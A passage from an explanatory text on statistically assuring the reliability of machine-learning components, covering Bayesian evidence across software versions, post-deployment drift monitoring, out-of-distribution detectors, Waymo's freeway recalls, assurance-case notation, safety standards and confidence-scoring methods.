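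Popov also objects that CBI overreacts to accidents. Two accidents in the 500 miles reduce the CBI probability that the rate is at most 2 per 1,000 to about 0.003%. In a 2026 talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov called the method too "brittle" for practical use.

But most of this fall comes from the floor, which Popov set at one accident per 100,000 miles. A car that safe would almost never have two accidents in 500 miles. The example's full prior puts the chance of a rate below 1 in 1,000 at less than 3%, but the CBI calculation did not use this information. Raising the floor to 1 in 2,000 would increase the CBI probability from 0.003% to about 6%. That is still a steep fall after two accidents, but a manufacturer with evidence for the higher floor could reasonably use it.

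## Keeping the claim valid after updates and changes in use

Test results and prior beliefs support a claim about one version of a system in one pattern of use. When developers retrain the model, they change which inputs it fails on, and when customers take it to a new site, they change how often each input occurs. After either change, nobody has yet measured the new failure probability.

Suppose a classifier passes 3,000 independent demands, which supports the claim that its failure probability is below 0.1%. A retrained version may be more accurate on average and still fail on inputs that the old one got right. The developer can rerun the 3,000 stored inputs, but if engineers also used them to choose between candidate versions, passing them all is weaker evidence than it was the first time.

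### How much old evidence carries over

For a component that only labels inputs, the developer can run both versions on unlabelled recordings from real use. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if they disagree, so

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + probability of disagreement

Labelling the disagreements gives a better estimate. Suppose the versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 images, and specialists find the new version right on 100 of these and the old one on 50. The new version's estimated failure probability is 0.5 percentage points lower (50/10,000), with a margin of error of about 0.24 points. This takes 150 labels instead of 10,000. This method does not work for a whole vehicle, because a different decision changes what the vehicle encounters next.

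Deaths are too rare for such a comparison. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a vehicle, A and B, or one vehicle in two cities. As in their single-version example, the assessor is 90% confident (θ = 0.9) that A meets the goal ε of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor also states a probability φ that B's death rate is no higher than A's. After n_A and n_B miles without a death, the confidence that B is at least as safe as human drivers is at least G / (G + H + D), where

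G = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

H = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

D = (1 − φ) × (1 − f)^n_A × (1 − p)^n_B

Here p is the death rate for human drivers and f is the floor, the lowest possible death rate. G is the weight on both versions meeting the goal, and H is the weight on both being slightly worse than human drivers. D is the weight on the worst case of the remaining doubt, in which A is almost perfect and B is slightly worse than human drivers.

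Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence in A. If B is certainly no worse than A (φ = 1), B needs no further miles. At φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million. At φ = 0.8, Zhao and colleagues read about 170 million from their graph, while the formula gives 177 million.

By the last figure, B needs far more driving than A did, even with A's record and an 80% belief that B is no worse. This is because the assessor's stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) that B meets the goal, rather than 90%. With that 70% prior and no record for A, the single-version theorem would require 194 million miles, so A's record helps, but not much.

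| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Guaranteed prior confidence that B meets the goal | Miles for B without A's record | Miles for B with A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 89% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 70% | 194 million | 177 million |

A's record helps so little at 80% because it cannot reduce the weight on D. An almost perfect A would also have driven 69 million miles without a death. Those miles cut the weight on both versions being worse than human drivers from 10% to 5%, but raise the weight on D from 20% to 21%. B's requirement never falls below about 161 million miles, however far A drives, and it starts to rise again once A has driven more than about 360 million miles.

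If a developer can repeat the original safety verification on B, and so justify 90% confidence in B directly, it should do so and start a new count toward 69 million miles. Otherwise, the value of the old record depends on φ. The developer's history of updates provides some evidence for φ. If one of the last 20 updates made the vehicle less safe, a φ of 99% is hard to defend. At the pace of Waymo's fleet in the first half of 2026, driving 19 million miles would take just over a month, and 177 million would take nearly eleven months. The software would probably change again before the fleet completed the 177 million miles.

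### What to log, and how to detect a change in the inputs

Even without an update, the conditions of use can drift from those of the test. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

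Monitoring starts with a log of every demand, including those without an alarm. For each demand, the operator needs to record the time and place, the software version, the input or a compressed copy, the conditions, the component's answer and confidence, and what the staff or vehicle did next. When the correct answer arrives, the operator adds it to the same record with its date.

The version matters most when an outside company runs the model and can change it without the hospital noticing. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, some months apart. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time, though randomness in its output may explain part of this.

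Detecting a shift in inputs requires no labels. For a single number such as a patient's age, the operator can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every age, it compares the share of patients at or below that age in the reference data and in the recent data, and takes the largest gap. With n patients in one group and m in the other, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

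The limit is 6.1 percentage points with 1,000 patients in each group. It falls to 0.6 points with 100,000 in each, so a harmless change will trigger an alarm. The operator should also set a minimum gap worth investigating, based on how much the failure rate differs between the conditions involved.

For images, Dolin and colleagues list maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares whole distributions and works well on data with many dimensions if the analyst chooses its settings well. They warn that tests on such data can easily miss real changes. A simpler check compares the model's outputs, such as the share of scans it flags or its average confidence, with those from an earlier period. None of these checks detects when the correct answer for the same input has changed, for example because sepsis has been redefined.

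### When the correct answers arrive late

Dolin and colleagues test for falling performance with a margin τ, the largest drop that clinicians would accept. If M₀ is the performance before release and M₁ the recent performance, the test raises an alarm only on strong evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

In their scheme, this test runs after a data test has found a change. It is safer to run it on a fixed schedule as well, because the data test may miss a change.

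Late labels can bias M₁. Suppose 100 women in one screening round have cancer and the program detects 70. Biopsies confirm these within weeks, but only 5 of the 30 missed cancers are found in the first three months. At that point, sensitivity appears to be 70/75, or 93%, instead of 70%. The operator should compare this figure with an earlier group's three-month figure, not its final one.

Even that comparison is weak, because if the true sensitivity fell to 60%, the three-month figure would fall only from 93% to 90%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women would fall by a seventh, which is easier to notice, but a drop in how common cancer is could have the same effect.

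Where specialists can judge an input immediately, they can label a small random sample every month. Suppose a classifier normally gets 2% of inputs wrong, specialists label 200 inputs a month, and the operator investigates if the classifier got nine or more of them wrong. The chance of a false alarm is 2% a month. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of detecting the change in any one month is 41%.

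### Limiting false alarms

A 2% chance of a false alarm each month means a 22% chance of at least one over a year. A hospital that tests 20 inputs every week at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a week even if nothing changes, and staff will soon stop investigating them.

Dividing the 5% by the number of tests prevents this, but makes each test so strict that it misses real changes. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods designed for continuous testing. One family of these methods keeps a running score that starts at 1. In the example above, each correct answer multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98 and each error multiplies it by 0.04/0.02 = 2. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 4% error rate divided by its probability at a 2% error rate. The operator raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the error rate stays at 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches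 20 is at most 1/20, however often the operator checks it. If the rate is 4% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 400 labels on average, which takes two months.

After a long good period, the score is close to zero, so it reacts slowly to a later decline. A CUSUM chart avoids this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. False alarms will then occur eventually, so the operator sets the alarm level to give an acceptable average time between them.

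An operator monitoring many hospitals or patient groups may prefer to limit the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues name two procedures for this, SAFFRON and e-BH. Testing each patient group separately is worth the extra alarms because a stable average can hide a decline in one group.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The tests above examine groups of inputs. Out-of-distribution detection checks each input as it arrives, so that the system can slow down or ask a person when an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign classifier to illustrate three kinds of problem input. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within that domain but has few examples in the training data. A third sign may be well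 represented in the data, but the model failed to learn it.

A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign if it looks different enough, and some chance of catching the rare one. It will probably miss the third sign, which resembles the training examples. Measuring the model's uncertainty may help with the third sign, unless the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If half of a component's failures occur on familiar-looking inputs, a detector that catches 95% of the others lowers a 1% failure rate only to about 0.5%.

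False alarms also limit detectors. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of familiar inputs. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. On a camera taking ten pictures a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Engineers therefore usually have to combine several frames or accept a less sensitive detector.

### A medical case: retraining under a plan approved in advance

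A manufacturer that retrains a medical device in response to an alarm may need the regulator's permission to release the updated version. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise future changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

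Such a plan has to fix the release test before anyone sees the retrained model. That is harder than it sounds, because manufacturers often update the test data along with the model. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), who work at the FDA, propose three measures to separate the effects. S(model | data) is the performance of a model on a test set:

learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)

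potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

Retention is the new model's average performance on all earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones.

In an invented example, a hospital is replacing its X-ray machines. The old model detects 85% of diseased patients on the old machine and 78% on the new one. After retraining, the model detects 80% on the old machine and 84% on the new one. Learning is 6 percentage points (84 − 78), potential is 7 (85 − 78), and retention is 80%, the retrained model's detection rate on the old machine. Comparing each model only on its own test set would show a fall from 85% to 84%, but not the 6-point gain on the new machine or the 5-point loss on the old one.

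Whether to release the update depends on the operational profile. If 70% of diseased patients still have their X-ray on the old machine, the update lowers overall sensitivity from 82.9% to 81.2%. It raises sensitivity only once that share falls below 55%. Until then, the hospital could run the old model on the old machine and the new model on the new one, if the plan allows it.

Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays while gradually replacing one patient population with another. When they retrained the whole network, learning kept up with potential and performance stayed fairly stable. When they retrained only the last layer, learning never reached potential and performance declined, although retention held steady. In a third experiment with faster changes, performance was highest when potential was lowest, which suggests that the test data had become easier.

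Their weights for retention depend on the age of the data. With three earlier test sets, the latest counts for 51% and the oldest for 19%. If the oldest set represents a group that still makes up half of the patients, the average could hide a serious loss of performance in that group, so an assessor should weight the sets by current use or set a minimum for each. The test sets also need to be large. Each of theirs had 150 diseased patients, so a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

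### A road case: Waymo's freeway service

Waymo's strong safety record comes from city streets, not freeways. In November 2025 the company began offering freeway rides to selected passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025). The street record could support the new service only to the extent that Waymo could show freeway driving was no more dangerous.

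According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

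The problem returned, and a later recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department's reasons included three cars entering a construction closure on US Route 101 and another apparently trying to get around a police traffic break, a spokesperson told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then halted freeway service in all five areas that had it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

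A monitor that counted only crashes would have missed the problem. Here, each encounter with a closure is a demand, and driving into the closure is a failure. The first filing reports 13 entries and the second reports 11, but neither gives the number of closures the cars encountered, so the counts cannot show whether the June update helped. If the cars had been entering 1% of closures, about 300 independent closures without an entry would have shown with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1%.

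Those closures must be different from one another. The 13 entries before the update took place on only three days, and seven of the entries were on the same day in the same region. Ten cars with the same software at one closure provide little more evidence than a single car, as with camera frames from one approach.

The filing gives two causes, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have helped with at most one of them. It might have flagged the scene when the software failed to recognise a construction zone. The other cause was a wrong decision to prioritise avoiding another hazard, which the software may have made in a scene that looked familiar.

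Waymo's fix for how its cars respond to school buses raises the same doubt about updates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. The regulator is now investigating whether the late-2025 update worked, because most known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The fleet was also growing, so a higher count does not prove a higher rate, but the continuing violations show that the update did not fully fix the problem.

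California will lift its restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. To do so convincingly, Waymo would set the highest acceptable rate of entries per closure in advance, then test the final software with a trained driver on board at many separate closures that engineers had not used to develop the fix. Any later change to how the software handles closures would require repeating at least part of that test.

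## Writing and judging the assurance case

The people who decide whether a system may operate have usually not run its tests. In an assurance case, the developer shows them how the test results support the claim and which assumptions the claim depends on. For example, when the underwater robot's classifier and monitor both did worse in murky water, the fault tree allowed the classifier to mislabel assets in at most 0.3% of approaches. Suppose engineers have since retrained the classifier and tested it on 1,000 approaches without an error.

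### One case, from the top claim to the test log

Bloomfield and colleagues write their safety arguments in claims-arguments-evidence notation. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a factual record, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports the claim above it. The notation has five standard types of argument, called blocks, and the robot's case uses each of them:

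1. Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The classifier is reliable enough" becomes "version 4.2 mislabels the asset in at most 0.3% of approaches during inspections of this wind farm".
2. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. Here, a claim about future approaches becomes a claim about approaches like those in the test.
3. Calculation derives the bound. With no errors in 1,000 independent approaches, the developer can claim the 0.3% bound with 95% confidence.
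4. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. "The test produced no errors" becomes "the log contains every approach" and "specialists checked every label".
5. Evidence incorporation connects each of these parts to a record, such as the log itself or the specialists' signed results.

Each step needs a side claim, which states why the step is valid. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but say that a real case must justify them. In a statistical argument, the side claims contain the assumptions. The table lists six assumptions for the robot, with an example of how the result is affected if each is false.

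| Side claim | Possible evidence | Example of the effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The test approaches match real use | Counts of conditions from mission logs | If water is murky in 18% of real approaches but only 10% of tests, the bound rises to about 0.5% |
| The approaches are independent | A test plan with many missions, days and places | If they come from 50 missions and results within a mission have a correlation of 0.1, the bound rises to about 0.9% |
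| The specialists notice wrong labels | Known errors that someone else has planted in the log | If they miss a fifth of errors, the bound rises to about 0.37% |
| Test results did not influence training or the choice of version | Access records, and a separate team that holds the data | If ten versions each have an error rate of 0.3%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck |
| The robot runs the version that engineers tested | File checksums, and tests on the robot's own computer | The result applies to a different classifier |
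| The monitor fails on at most 12.8% of wrong labels | Tests with deliberately wrong labels | The 0.3% target is too loose |

The developer can repair some of these weaknesses with little extra testing. Another 80 murky approaches without an error would bring the first bound back to 0.3%. If the specialists find all 14 planted errors, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than a fifth of such errors.

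The clean test log can't support the last side claim, because the monitor never had to respond to a wrong label. Engineers would have to feed the robot wrong labels on purpose. If the monitor caught 22 in a row, they could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 12.8% of them. But they would need to run these tests mostly in murky water, where real errors are most likely.

For the fourth side claim, the National Academies recommend that the verification team be separate from the team that builds the component and write its own requirements for test data. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid.

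Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt the case a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a report that version 4.2 mislabelled several cables in another harbour. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the specialists may have seen the classifier's answer before they chose the correct label. The developer adds each defeater to the case and answers it with further claims and evidence. A reviewer can then see which doubts the developer considered and judge whether the answers are convincing.

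### What the standards and regulators require

None of the main standards for vehicles and medical devices sets a maximum failure probability for learned components, but only some require the manufacturer to set one.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of these standards. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures (fewer than one in 100 million hours for the strictest class). For software, it prescribes development methods instead. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL expected the next edition in 2027, with the software part adapted to machine learning.

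A detector can overlook a pedestrian even if nothing in the car has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*) covers such hazards, which arise from inadequate specification or performance. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and can derive a test distance from them. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* is the first part of a planned series of full standards on the same subject.

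UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Its scope describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. UL 4600 also attaches safety performance indicators to claims, as Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the indicator crosses it, the claim no longer holds. For the robot, an indicator could be the number of wrong labels found in each month's sample.

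*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes a method specifically for learned components. It combines standard argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. A failure bound can be one of the safety requirements, but developers have to derive it from the system's hazards themselves.

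For medical devices, ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In principle, manufacturers must therefore estimate the probability of harm to a person, rather than of a wrong output. The final draft of the standard's machine-learning supplement, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, *Medical devices*, 2026), tells manufacturers who cannot estimate this probability to estimate the risk from severity alone. A program that rarely missed strokes would then be rated as risky as one that often did, so the manufacturer would have to rely on other protection, such as a doctor's review. The draft also advises setting acceptance criteria at the start, so that test results cannot influence them, and considering failures that the user would not notice.

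*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), by the testing and certification organisation NSF, praises the supplement's list of hazards but criticises its lack of quantitative guidance. The supplement mentions sample sizes, the reliability of labels and thresholds for detecting drift without explaining how to determine them. It also excludes large language models and generative AI, but NSF points out that this boundary is unclear when a manufacturer uses a language model as a classifier.

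| Document | Status in December 2026 | Failure probability for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition; revision in draft | Not required |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition; work on a revision began in July 2026 | Manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; first two parts of the new series registered October 2026 | Manufacturer sets the requirements |
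| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Manufacturer sets thresholds for the indicators |
| AMLAS | Version 1, February 2021 | Developer sets the requirements |
| ISO 14971 | 2019 edition | Probability of harm, where the manufacturer can estimate it |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Published June 2026 | Severity alone, where the manufacturer cannot |

US and EU device law does not set a general figure either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a device is equivalent to an existing one, or whether evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Since February 2026, its quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to manage risk while they design and make a device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Under the EU's AI Act, makers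 of high-risk systems must also state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date of this requirement for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by a year.

### Should a learned component have a number?

Civil aviation, like ISO 26262, relies on a rigorous process rather than numerical targets for software. Engineers disagree about whether this approach works for learned components.

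Learned components make errors at significant rates because sensors do not capture everything and learning is statistical. The rest of the system has to compensate for these errors, so its designers need to know how often they occur to decide how much protection to add. The National Academies therefore want developers to measure every learned component's error rate in each scenario, with stricter limits where an error would do more harm.

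One objection is that such rates look more precise than they are. The National Academies accept that the estimated error rate of a detector for unfamiliar objects is valid only if the test objects resemble those it will encounter in use, which nobody can check before deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that many AI systems have no stable ground truth, so developers can only compare them with people or older systems that nobody certified. A measured rate also goes out of date when a supplier changes its language model without notice.

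Another objection is that testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates, such as one in 100 million demands. Those who favour process evidence would rather rely on careful design, good data management and independent review.

These objections justify reporting the uncertainty, but they do not show that process evidence can replace measurement. Kuhn and Buettner trained four networks to find cancer that were almost equally accurate at familiar hospitals but differed widely in accuracy at a new one, a difference that records of careful training would not have revealed.

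The robot's case needs both test results and process records. Process records alone cannot show that its classifier meets the 0.3% limit. But the test result is valid only if the side claims are true, and several of them depend on records of how people planned the tests, labelled the data and controlled the versions. If testing cannot show that a system meets its target, the developer can report the bound that the tests support and argue for the rest by other means, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify completely.

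### Calculating confidence in the argument

The 95% confidence in the robot's bound assumes that the side claims are true. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the six side claims can be at least 70% sure that all of them hold (1 − 6 × 0.05), however the doubts are related, and 74% sure if the doubts are independent. The remaining 26% to 30% is the chance that the argument fails to show that the classifier meets its target, not the chance that the classifier misses it.

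Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations, several of which use subjective logic. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against, belief is usually r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the remainder, as in CUBICS.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, show how to combine such opinions from the evidence up to the top claim. They also assign an opinion to each link in the argument, because a claim may be false even if the evidence for it is sound. Their example sets belief in every link to 0.95. With complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim was 0.86. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the three pieces of evidence, it was 0.74,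 with disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21.

The missing 0.14 in the first result comes entirely from the links, whose values were chosen for illustration. One supporting claim had no evidence, but this did not lower the result because another claim supported the same conclusion. The method also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but they often are not, for example when several test results come from the same dataset.

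Herd and Heinemann update the opinions while a system operates. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. The formulas give a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, before an adjustment for doubts about the data. This is almost exactly the share of cones that the detector found, and the calculation does not use the share it is required to find. The belief would therefore be the same whether the claim was that the detector finds more than 90% of cones or more than 99%. If the detections are independent, the test results make the first claim nearly certain to be true and the second nearly certain to be false.

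During operation, a frame counts against the claim if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Such frames lower belief in the claim immediately, and other frames raise it gradually. In simulation, belief fell after errors and then slowly recovered, as intended. However, a detector that missed 40% of the nearby cones in every frame would never lower belief. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so belief would rise while the car drove along an empty road. On a real road, the monitor would also need another way to count the cones.

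Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a confidence figure that varies with weather and lighting for a self-parking car's obstacle detector. A car could slow down when the figure drops. This use is more modest than approving a design, and developers can test it by checking whether the detector makes more errors when the figure is low.

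These methods also take time. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that applying one to an argument with about 350 elements takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. Their own method was the fastest of the three they compared. They assumed, based on intuition, that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, but checking how specialists labelled a dataset could easily take an hour. An argument of this size has about 132 pieces of evidence, so at an hour each the judgements alone would take 132 hours.

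The two subjective-logic studies show that the calculations are feasible and that a reviewer can trace how doubt about one item affects the top claim. Neither tests whether systems with higher scores fail less often, so there is no basis yet for a pass mark such as 0.9. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating confidence as a research topic and expect that in many cases reviewers will simply judge whether each doubt still matters. The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same argument, for instance to decide which missing evidence to collect first.

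### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can learn a lot from how the developer answers a few direct questions.

| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| What did you leave out as not safety-relevant, and who decided? | The developer excluded types of error after seeing the results, or cannot link the exclusions to the hazard analysis |
| Did you measure the operational profile or assume it? | "The dataset is representative", without dates, places or counts |
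| Who labelled the data, and could they see the component's answer? | Nobody knows how often two labellers disagreed, or the component helped to produce the labels |
| Did test data influence training, thresholds or the choice of version? | Images from the same mission or patient are in both sets, or the developer reports only the last of many test runs |
| How many independent demands did you test? | A large number of frames or scans, but no number of missions or patients |
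| When did you set the pass mark? | The document that contains it is dated after the test |
| Which test runs did you discard? | The developer removed "invalid" runs without recording why |
| What is the failure rate in the worst conditions? | Only an overall average is available |
| Where does the prior confidence come from? | The developer used one convenient value and did not try others |
| How often does the backup catch this component's errors? | The developer multiplied two failure rates measured separately |
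| What would make you withdraw the claim? | No indicator has a threshold, or nobody has the authority to stop operation |
| Which doubts remain? | "None" |

The reviewer should also ask for the raw log and recalculate the main figure. For the robot, this means counting the missions, checking how many approaches were in murky water and confirming that the version number never changes.

A reviewer can sometimes approve a narrower use of the system when one answer in the case is weak. Suppose the robot's developer cannot say how often the water at the wind farm is murky. The reviewer could approve inspections in clear water only, provided that the robot can reliably tell when the water is clear. The classifier made no errors in 900 clear-water approaches, which supports an upper bound of about 0.33% on its error rate there, slightly above the original limit. But the monitor fails in only 0.5%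 of clear-water approaches, so if the monitor and classifier fail independently in clear water, the robot would meet its target even with a classifier error rate of 8%.
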